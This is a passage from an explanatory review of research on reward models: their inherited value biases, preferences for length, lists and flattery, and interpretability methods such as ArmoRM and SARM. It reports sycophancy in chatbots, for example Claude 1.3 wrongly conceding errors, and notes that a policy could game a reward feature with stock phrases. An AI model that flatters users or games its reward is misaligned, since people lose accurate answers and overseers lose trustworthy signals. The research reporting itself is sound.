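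Affectionate words still scored well, and strings of code still scored badly. The search also found an effect of formatting, which no list of single tokens could show. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" at 4.6 on its own and at 9.0 between the asterisks that mark bold type. "HOPE" scored about 4.2, so bold type made far more difference than the choice between the two words. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 4.4 points implausibly implies that people should prefer the bold version almost 99% of the time.

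One-word answers therefore show a reward model's associations, but not how much those associations affect the score of a 300-word response, where accuracy, tone and layout also matter. The longer searches covered only one small reward model and produced mostly ungrammatical text that a policy trained with a KL penalty would be unlikely to write. The study did not train a policy to test whether it would pick up the same preferences.

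### Values inherited from the base model

The split between "love" and "freedom" also appeared in other reward models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested for it with a psychologists' dictionary of words for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The researchers gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of the "greatest thing" and "worst thing" prompts and compared the median ranks of the two groups of words.

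For positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for negative prompts, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the prompt. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with 3.7 and 2.3 on average, compared with five and zero for the Gemma-based models.

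A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Llama-based models favoured words for authority and fairness, and Gemma-based models favoured words for care, loyalty and sanctity. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models favoured the words more whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst, so those three differences may be weak evidence about values.

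To find the source, Christian and colleagues examined the language models that the reward models were trained from. They measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to each agency or communion noun as an answer to the same prompts. The same split appeared in the instruction-tuned versions and in the pretrained versions, which had not yet had any preference training.

They also treated the difference between the two models as a reward model in its own right. The formula behind DPO gives the scores that would turn one policy into another, so one can ask which scores would turn Gemma into Llama. The plain formula uses the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and this can be enormous for junk tokens that neither model would ever write. The researchers therefore weighted it by the average probability:

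score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

where p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If p = 0.2 and q = 0.6, the score is 0.44. If p is 10⁻¹⁴ and q is 10⁻⁹, the logarithm of the ratio is 11.5, but the score is practically zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, all ten words came out on top.

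Between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. This comparison used only the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

### How much preference data removes the difference?

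To test whether preference training overwrites these leanings, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and data, and ran the token search on copies saved every 1,000 steps.

| Preference data | Gap between Llama and Gemma at the end |
|---|---|
| 13,000 to 53,000 pairs, Unified Feedback | Still present, but smaller with more data |
| About 77,000 pairs, Skywork | Narrowed early, then stayed open |
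| About 106,000 pairs, Unified Feedback | Mostly gone |
| Over 630,000 pairs, another developer's reward models | Still large |

With the Skywork data, the two reward models' rankings moved closer together at first. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice", and the Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families". The rankings settled after about a third of the training, but a gap remained. The reward models in the last row came from a method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings. In another experiment, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based model did, and training on 100,000 preference pairs didn't close its gap with either of the others.

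The figure of 100,000 pairs is therefore not a safe threshold. It comes from experiments on small models and two kinds of value, using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the parameters might remove more of the difference.

This inheritance probably happens because many different reward models fit the same preference data equally well, as Casper and colleagues pointed out. Few preference pairs compare freedom with love, so a reward model can fit the data without changing its initial preference between them. Malik and colleagues found that PPO works best when the reward model and the policy come from the same line of models, but if both favor communion, the reward model won't correct the policy, and the KL penalty will keep the policy close to where it started.

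### Changing one feature of a response

A counterfactual test checks whether a reward model rewards a feature such as length or flattery by comparing its scores for two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. A correlation between length and score across different responses doesn't show whether the model rewards length itself, because longer answers often contain more information as well.

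Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features this way in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. Rewriting a response can change more than the intended feature, so they had GPT-4o exaggerate the feature in each response, then remove it from that rewrite, and they compared the two rewrites. They used 100 questions for each feature, and three people judged each pair. They tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data, and three LLM judges.

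On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. The LLM judges chose the sycophantic version 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, which is worrying for anyone who replaces human labellers with AI feedback.

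Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response used a list, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. In the counterfactual pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models may therefore have turned slight tendencies in the data into strong preferences.

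The rates of disagreement are an imperfect measure of reward model error, however. People could declare a tie, and the published formula seems to count a majority for "tie" as a preference for the plain version. A reward model that slightly favoured the other version would then be counted as wrong. Where people split evenly, as they did on flattery, even a good reward model will often disagree with the majority vote of three people.

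To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response showed the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and kept the original label. They then trained the reward models further on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

| Feature | What the rewrite adds | Change in disagreement with people, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Many general claims in place of a few specific ones | −22.8 |
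| Jargon | Needless technical terms | −17.1 |
| Length | More words with little more content | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | Praise for the user and agreement with their view | +3.8 |
| Structure | A list in place of prose | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in RewardBench scores. Results got worse in the last two rows because the reward models had not overvalued those features to begin with. Their preference for lists was already about as strong as people's, and their preference for flattery was slightly weaker. The new pairs can only weaken a preference, so a developer should measure the bias before trying to remove it. The study also trained no policies, and a bias that is weaker in a test could still grow under PPO.

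*Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) took the opposite approach and gave the reward model features such as length and toxicity as separate inputs. This made it better at telling chosen from rejected responses in Anthropic's public comparisons. The weight on each added input is easy to inspect, but the model still receives the full text, so a low weight on length doesn't prove that length has no effect.

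### "I am a woman"

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, added a short statement such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of responses and ran two tests. In the first, the two responses were identical apart from the opening, so an unbiased reward model should prefer each one half the time. In the second, they added different openings to a better and a worse response and measured the change in the model's accuracy.

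Their main example was a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a Reddit forum for legal advice, with upvotes as labels. It preferred a response that began with "I am a woman." to the same response without an opening 98.8% of the time. "I am a man." also beat no opening 93% of the time, so much of the effect comes from personal statements in general. But "I am a woman." beat "I am a man." 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." only to the worse response lowered the reward model's accuracy from 79% to 61%. Among openings that stated a race, "I am black." did best. With Anthropic's machine-written responses, the reward models preferred no opening, and "white" usually beat "black".

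Kumar and colleagues attribute most of this to the preference data. Before training on the Reddit data, the language models had different preferences when prompted to choose. Flan-T5-Large preferred "white" to "hispanic", for example, and Falcon-7B the reverse. After training, they all showed much the same preferences. That seems to contradict the finding that reward models keep the values of their base models, but the two studies tested different things. Reddit comments probably contain many personal statements, which readers reward or ignore, so the data can teach a reward model something about them. The data can teach it much less about freedom and love. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by measuring both effects in the same reward models.

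The remedy was to add three copies of each training pair, with random openings on both responses and the label unchanged. Accuracy then depended much less on the openings, and the preferences between groups almost disappeared, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs. Training with racial openings also reduced the effect of gendered ones, though by less than training with gendered openings did. The test is deliberately artificial, since a chatbot rarely begins an answer by stating its race or gender. It doesn't show whether the remedy would work for subtler cues such as dialect, although Kumar and colleagues cite work by Mire and colleagues in which reward models penalised African American Language.

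### Describing the preference data in words

In these tests, the researchers examined features they already suspected. A developer can also search the preference data for unexpected patterns before training anything.

Inverse Constitutional AI, proposed by Findeis and colleagues in 2024, derives a short list of principles from preference labels. A language model reads preference pairs and generates rules that could explain them, such as "choose the more concise response". The method merges similar rules, tests how well each one predicts the labels, and keeps the best. The researchers then gave the list to a language model and measured how many of the original labels the model could reproduce. They used artificial data, whose true principles they knew, and real data that included votes from Chatbot Arena and ratings from PRISM. On the real data, a language model might match many of the labels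 without seeing any principles, so the list should be judged by how much it improves on that baseline.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the text of the responses instead. They convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content and style. A sparse autoencoder rewrites these numbers as a few active features, many of which people can describe in words, such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". The method then selects the features that predict which response people chose.

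This separates what a dataset's labellers preferred from what the dataset can measure, which depends on how its paired responses differ. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six well-known datasets.

The preferences differed sharply between datasets. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while the labellers for PRISM and for Anthropic's comparisons disliked them. A developer who pools these datasets therefore trains on contradictory labels, much as in Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment with helpfulness and harmlessness. Visitors to the arena tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

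That last finding also gave Movva and colleagues a way to test their descriptions. They relabelled the harmful examples in the arena data, which improved safety by 37% without lowering general performance. This is stronger evidence than predictive accuracy, because a feature can predict the labels without being the reason for them. For example, Reddit users may upvote jokes because they find them funny, or because jokes tend to be short and appear early in a discussion. In the second case, relabelling the jokes would target humour when the upvotes were actually due to length and timing.

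A developer also can't learn from a description of the data what a reward model inherits from its base model. A developer couldn't have predicted from the Skywork pairs that Llama would keep its preference for freedom, or Gemma its preference for love. Finding this out required scoring the words with the trained reward models.

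## Can a reward model's scores be explained from the inside?

Token search and counterfactual tests show what a reward model scores highly, but only for the words and features researchers think to try. Studying the model's internal computation might reveal what it would reward in responses nobody has tested. Some researchers build reward models whose scores are easy to break down into parts, while others try to interpret models trained in the usual way.

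### Scores for named attributes

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM, which predicts 19 ratings, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, before it combines them into a score. If 60% of a high score turned out to come from length, a developer could see this and correct it. ArmoRM computes a score in four steps:

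1. A linear layer on top of a frozen reward model predicts the 19 ratings. It learned them from eight datasets that mark each response separately, which keeps the strength of preference that preference pairs discard.
2. Most of the ratings rise with verbosity, so ArmoRM subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each. The multiples are chosen to leave no rank correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset.
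3. A small network called the gate reads only the prompt and gives each rating a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Safety should get a large weight when the prompt is dangerous and a small one when it is a maths problem.
4. The score is the weighted sum of the adjusted ratings.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its frozen network. It gained most on hard chat and reasoning, and did slightly worse on easy chat. The extra ratings and the ten preference datasets used to train the gate may explain the gain just as well as the new structure does.

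The explanation also stops at the 19 ratings. It can show that a goldfish poem scored well because of its helpfulness rating, but not why the poem got that rating. If the people or models who supplied the marks favored tidy formatting, the helpfulness rating partly measures tidy formatting.

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* that some of ArmoRM's attributes are redundant and that nobody tested its individual ratings. Their own model uses ten concepts and, like ArmoRM, weights them according to the prompt. It also estimates its uncertainty about each concept. GPT-4o supplied the labels by judging which of two responses showed more of a given concept, such as coherence or honesty.

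Labelling every pair for ten concepts is expensive, so they tested ways of choosing which labels to buy. The model learned the concepts faster from the labels expected to reduce its uncertainty most than from labels chosen at random, with similar accuracy on overall preferences. They didn't compare it with an ordinary reward model, so the results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using concepts. The model also learns from preference labels and concept labels at the same time, so its "coherence" number could carry other information that helps predict preferences.

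### A score made of sparse features

SARM, which Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) present in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, needs no attribute labels. The researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, taken at the ends of sentences in web text. They then discarded the upper half of the Llama model and attached the autoencoder's encoder to the lower half, with one weight for each feature. Finally they trained the lower layers and the weights on the Skywork preference pairs, leaving the encoder fixed. The score is

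score = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

where z is how strongly a feature is active and w is its weight. GPT-4o named the features by reading texts that activated them.

Suppose someone asks how to get into an ex-partner's email account. One response politely refuses, and the other gives instructions in a mocking tone. The weights below come from SARM, but the strengths are invented.

| Feature | Weight | Refusal: strength and contribution | Instructions: strength and contribution |
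|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 | 1,000, +0.71 | 0, 0 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 | 0, 0 | 800, −0.70 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 | 0, 0 | 200, −0.17 |
| Total | | +0.71 | −0.87 |

With a gap of 1.57 points, the model predicts that people will prefer the refusal 83% of the time. If the instructions were polite, the gap would shrink to 1.41 and the prediction to 80%, so the mocking tone matters much less than the advice.

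A real score is harder to interpret because many features can contribute to it. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, SARM has 65,536 features, and up to 192 can be active at once. The feature names are also less precise than they sound. One of the texts that activated "ethical considerations" was "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A policy could raise its reward through that feature by ending every answer with a polite stock phrase.

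Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could control the model by changing one weight. They found the feature most closely associated with safe responses in one benchmark, multiplied its weight by a constant, and scored the responses in another benchmark. Scores rose for safe responses to dangerous prompts and barely changed elsewhere. This shows that the feature is active mainly where it should be. Given that, the formula guarantees that other scores barely change, since a weight can't affect the score of a response in which its feature is inactive.

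SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork reward model, so a readable model need not be less accurate. Versions built from a smaller Llama scored 62.5 and 64.2. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score from 73.6 to 68.4. It would also be useful to compare SARM with an ordinary scoring layer at the same depth, trained on the same pairs. SARM is about 10 points behind the best ordinary reward model in Malik and colleagues' ranking.

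### Taking an ordinary score apart

An ordinary reward model's score can also be written as a sum of contributions from the model's components. Each layer of a language model adds two outputs to the internal state, one from attention, which moves information between words, and one from a feedforward block, which processes that information. The score is a linear function of the final state, so the sum is exact. A model with 32 layers has 65 contributions, two from each layer and one from the input, plus a constant.

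Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for this kind of analysis, to calculate each component's contribution to the score in a Skywork reward model and ArmoRM, on about 695 RewardBench pairs per model. Nadaf then swapped each component's output between the better and the worse response and measured how much the score changed. If the contributions explained the score, the components with the largest contributions should have had the largest effects. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM.

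Suppose one component adds 2 points for a polite tone, and a later component subtracts 1.5 points whenever the first is active. The first component contributes 2 points to the sum, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5. The decomposition is therefore arithmetically correct but misleading about causes. Swapping also has a weakness, because it can create internal states that no real response would produce.

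In the Skywork model, half of the final score difference between two responses appeared only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it appeared 64 to 78% of the way through. However, this method applies the last layer's weights to every layer. Earlier layers may contain the same information in another form, as SARM's ability to score responses from a layer halfway through the network suggests.

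Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, left the language model unchanged and built a small reward model on its activations. They counted how often each sparse feature was active in chosen and rejected responses, and kept the 128 features most typical of each. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so a response's position along these 256 directions gives 256 numbers, which a small network turns into a score. It has less than 1% of the trainable parameters of the usual reward models they tested. With Gemma 2 9B, they compared several inputs to that small network:

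| Input | Accuracy on SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Position along the 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Position along random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Strength of the selected features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Random directions, which have no meaning, came within 3 points of the selected ones, so the method's accuracy is weak evidence that the selected features explain people's preferences. The strengths of the features, which can be named, did worse than position along the selected directions. However, when Liu and colleagues used SparseRM to filter training data for DPO, the resulting policies scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than when they filtered with the reward model that read all the activations.

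### Reading the trained policy

A policy may learn something different from what its reward was meant to teach. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues therefore examined the insides of policies instead of reward models in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023). They trained small language models on feedback they knew in full. In one task, they used PPO to reward positive words in film reviews, scored with a public list that rates words from −4 to +4. In two others, they used DPO to train models to favour helpful and harmless answers in one task and toxic answers in the other.

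The researchers used sparse autoencoders to rewrite the activations of the five layers that training had changed most. They then trained probes, simple models that make predictions from activations. For the film reviews, they compared sentences such as "That movie was great" and "That movie was awful" with a neutral version. The probe used the distance between the activations as a measure of how strongly the policy distinguished the sentences.

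For the two DPO tasks, the probes distinguished positive from negative examples at least 99.8% of the time. This result is not conclusive because the figures cover only models after preference training, and a language model without this training may also separate toxic text from harmless text.

The film reviews were a harder test because the probes had to recover each word's rating. They usually got the sign right, but the rank correlation with the true ratings was at most 0.09 and was statistically significant for only one of three models. For one model, the probe gave "precious" a rating of −0.8 instead of +2.7. Marks and colleagues also disabled the features that GPT-4 had judged relevant to the task. The average reward fell by 5% in one model and 13% in another, and stayed the same in the third, so these features account for little of what the policies had learned.

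Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, made training easier to interpret by restricting what it could change. They froze two Gemma 2 models and trained an adapter that could only strengthen or weaken sparse features at one layer. They trained it on preference pairs using SimPO, a method related to DPO but without a reference policy or KL penalty. A language model sorted the features by their descriptions into "style" (punctuation, lists and other formatting) and "alignment" (ethics, safety and honesty), though many fit neither category.

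The researchers then cancelled the adapter's changes to one group at a time and measured the preference loss, which rises when the cancelled changes were useful.

| | Loss, 2 billion parameters | Loss, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| All changes active | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment changes cancelled | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style changes cancelled | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both cancelled | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Per feature, style mattered nearly 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly 6 times as much in the larger one. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models overvalue length and formatting. But it doesn't quite show that style outweighs content, because a feature for correct arithmetic, for example, would be in neither group. The preference labels came from ArmoRM, so the adapter may partly have learned ArmoRM's biases.

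The adapted models also wrote very badly. The larger model's win rate in open-ended conversation fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on a set of school maths problems from 76% to zero. Ferrao and colleagues present the adapter as a diagnostic tool, not an alternative to normal training. Even so, an explanation of how the adapter lowered its loss may not apply to a policy that still writes sensible answers.

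### How to test an explanation

The usual test of a feature's description checks only how well it predicts when the feature is active. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes how a language model writes the description from examples, then uses it to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The description's score is the share of correct predictions.

A description can pass this test without covering the feature's effect. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes both the text that activates a feature and the change the feature makes to a language model's output. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features where both were reliable. This matters less in SARM, because a feature affects the score only through its weight. In an ordinary reward model, later layers can use the feature in ways that its description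 doesn't suggest.

Features that researchers find by starting from a reward can be vague as well. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) links one feature to procedural words such as "remember" and "must", but the feature also responds to common function words. The paper doesn't claim that the features it names cause the model's reasoning.

To test whether a feature causes a score, researchers have to change the feature and predict the new score. Nadaf's results show that this step is necessary even when the decomposition is exact. The test is more convincing if they write down the prediction before making the change and use responses that weren't used to find the feature.

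An explanation is even more useful if it predicts how a policy will behave after training. Ferrao and colleagues came close to testing this by training new adapters that couldn't change the style features. Scores on TruthfulQA rose from 56.1 to 60.1 in the smaller model and from 62.1 to 62.8 in the larger one, as expected if style had been crowding out truthfulness. But the larger model's win rate recovered only to 5.6%. Its maths score rose from zero to 19%, while the smaller model's fell from 7% to 2%. The researchers attribute this difference to how entangled the features are in each model, but they arrived at that explanation after seeing the results.

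Another test is to plant a flaw. A developer could train a reward model to overvalue any answer that mentions goldfish, then give it to investigators who don't know about the flaw. Some would have access to the model's activations, while others could only score responses of their choice. The developer could check their findings against the planted flaw. If the first group found it more often or sooner, that would show that the internal methods help. Marks and colleagues knew the true feedback, but they designed their probes around it, so their study wasn't a blind search.

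A method that finds a planted flaw might not find flaws that arise on their own. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem with their detector of planted behaviour.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the right features?

SARM, SparseRM and both studies of policies depend on sparse autoencoders. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check the autoencoders' features directly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reasoned that the right features should at least make it easier to detect concepts in a model's activations.

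They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used sparse features, and others used five standard methods without an autoencoder. For each task, they picked the best method on validation data, once with the sparse probes included and once without. Including the sparse probes slightly lowered average performance under normal conditions and made no meaningful difference when examples were scarce or one answer was rare. In direct comparisons, sparse probes also did no better with wrong labels, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

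One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but was inactive on the French translation. If a reward model relied on such a feature, an explanation that worked in English would fail in French.

Kantamneni and colleagues cite two earlier studies with more positive results. In one, sparse autoencoders identified unwanted features in a preference model, and in the other they helped to remove bias from a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that each study covered a single example, and that the comparisons varied in rigour. Their own results also depended heavily on the comparison. Sparse probes that could combine information from a whole text won on 19.6% of tasks, but this fell to 8.7% once the standard probes could do so too.

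Kantamneni and colleagues concede that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a model's true concepts might give probes only a mild advantage. Their tasks also start from a concept someone has already named, whereas a developer looking for a reward model's unknown flaws needs suggestions of what to look for. A list of features with descriptions can provide them, and Movva and colleagues used sparse features this way on preference data.

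Kantamneni and colleagues' own work gives this reply some support. Sparse autoencoder features led them to notice that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, and that machine-written texts in another dataset usually ended in a full stop. They showed only afterwards that standard probes could also have revealed both problems. For reward models, this suggests using sparse features to identify possible problems and counterfactual tests to check them.

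### Are written reasons explanations?

Generative reward models write reasons for their verdicts, but those reasons may not explain the verdicts. A verdict may depend on the written reason, or the activations may have determined it before the model wrote anything. The R-Align study measured only whether such reasons were sound, and a model can write a sound reason that did not produce its verdict.

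Unsound reasons can still be a useful warning, as they were in that study. But researchers would have to test a reason like any other explanation before treating it as one. If a reward model's stated reason for preferring a comforting reply is the bullet points, a researcher can rewrite the reply as plain prose and run the model again. If the preference is just as strong, the bullet points weren't the reason. This test needs no access to activations, so outsiders could also run it on commercial LLM judges.

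## What else changes in a model trained on preferences?

A reward model scores one response at a time, so even a complete explanation of its scores would miss anything that shows up only across many responses or in situations no labeller saw. For example, a policy may write a poem about a goldfish that deserves its high score, but give nearly the same poem to everyone who asks. Training on preferences can also make a policy more agreeable, less accurate about how certain it is, or more likely to cheat at tasks the labels never covered. Some side effects are welcome, such as better performance on unfamiliar prompts.

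### Better on new prompts, but less varied

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three methods on Llama 7B: fine-tuning on examples, best-of-16 with the fine-tuned model, and PPO. They tested the models on summarising Reddit posts and following instructions, with GPT-4 judging each response against a reference answer. They then tried less familiar prompts, giving the summarisation models news articles and the instruction-following models a broader set of requests, followed by requests with several dependent steps.

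PPO beat plain fine-tuning on every set of prompts. On news articles, all three methods lost about the same amount of quality, so PPO did better there mainly because it started out better. The multi-step requests were the only set on which PPO lost much less quality than fine-tuning.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on how much worse a policy can do on new data than on its training data. The bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times the data halves it. The proof assumes a linear reward model and training data that cover its features well. Bounds of this kind normally concern new prompts from the same source, so this one probably doesn't explain the multi-step result.

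Training on preferences also reduced variety. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts, and PPO's summaries of any one post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the fine-tuned model's. Summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16 used the same reward model without making summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model can't be the whole cause.

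In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, raising β, the weight on the KL penalty, lowered both quality and variety. It should have restored variety, because a large β keeps the ideal policy close to the starting one. They don't explain the result. Perhaps PPO had not got near the ideal policy.

They saw no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models, and suspected this was because their measures suit short texts. The fine-tuned model may also have had less variety to lose, because it had learned from the outputs of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that had itself been trained with RLHF.

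### Do people prefer typical text?

Variety would also shrink if labellers tended to choose the more predictable of two equally good responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Leaving out a noise term, they write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the response's real quality and α is the extra credit people give to text that was already probable under the starting model. Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives

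π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for equally good responses, so only the power γ changes their relative shares. Suppose the starting model writes three equally good goldfish poems 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α equals β, then γ is 2 and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. If α is four times β, the first poem's share rises to 97%. This would happen even with a reward model that matched the labellers perfectly, so it is a different problem from overoptimisation.

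To check for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with the same correctness rating from NVIDIA's HelpSteer data. The response that was more probable under a pretrained model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

That is decent evidence that raters prefer probable text, but weaker evidence that this preference causes the loss of variety. Helpfulness covers more than correctness, and a clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and more useful, in which case preferring it isn't a bias. The estimate of α is also hard to use in the formula, because the fit used log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 becomes 0.0057, and with β = 0.1, γ is only about 1.06. Long responses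 can differ enormously in probability, so even a γ this close to 1 might matter, but the estimate doesn't settle whether it does.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, along with the probability of each. In creative writing this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. When people rated pairs of jokes from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the average was 1.83 for ordinary prompting, 2.93 for asking for five jokes without probabilities, and 3.01 for the new method. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that the method did about as well as asking for all the answers at once, or worse. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from asking for several answers together. Either way, much of the variety remains after training, and a different prompt can bring it out.

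### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar answers are within one model and between different models. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests from chatbot users and had each of 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times each. They compared answers by the similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical meanings. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the model's answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

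In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map, the answers formed two visible groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute how to interpret these figures. Answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, are a poor baseline because two answers to the same request share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues concede in the revised version of their paper that the comparison isn't matched. When Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, 20 to 32% of the pairs had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain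 all of their similarity.

The time metaphor also looks different in Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample from 15 newer models, where 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river, 13.6% compared it to a weaver, and the rest used a range of rarer images. The answers are still heavily concentrated on one image, and time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. But there is no human baseline, and a few hundred people asked to write a metaphor about time might also choose a river very often.

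Both studies looked at finished models, so neither shows how much of the sameness comes from preference training. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes.

### Where does sycophancy come from?

Labellers may also favour responses that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. When a user challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even hesitantly.

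The researchers then asked whether the labels had encouraged this. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression on those features predicted the labellers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest, and more truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

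Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that persuasively agreed with the user. Claude 2's reward model preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates the problem. The sycophantic replies were the best of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no details, so the reward model may have been rewarding elaboration. It usually preferred explained corrections to sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

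Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N reduced how often responses accepted a user's wrong answer or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, repeating the mistake about the poem became more common, as did biased feedback on work the user liked or disliked. The reward model selected less sycophantic responses when the researchers put a request for truthfulness before the conversation.

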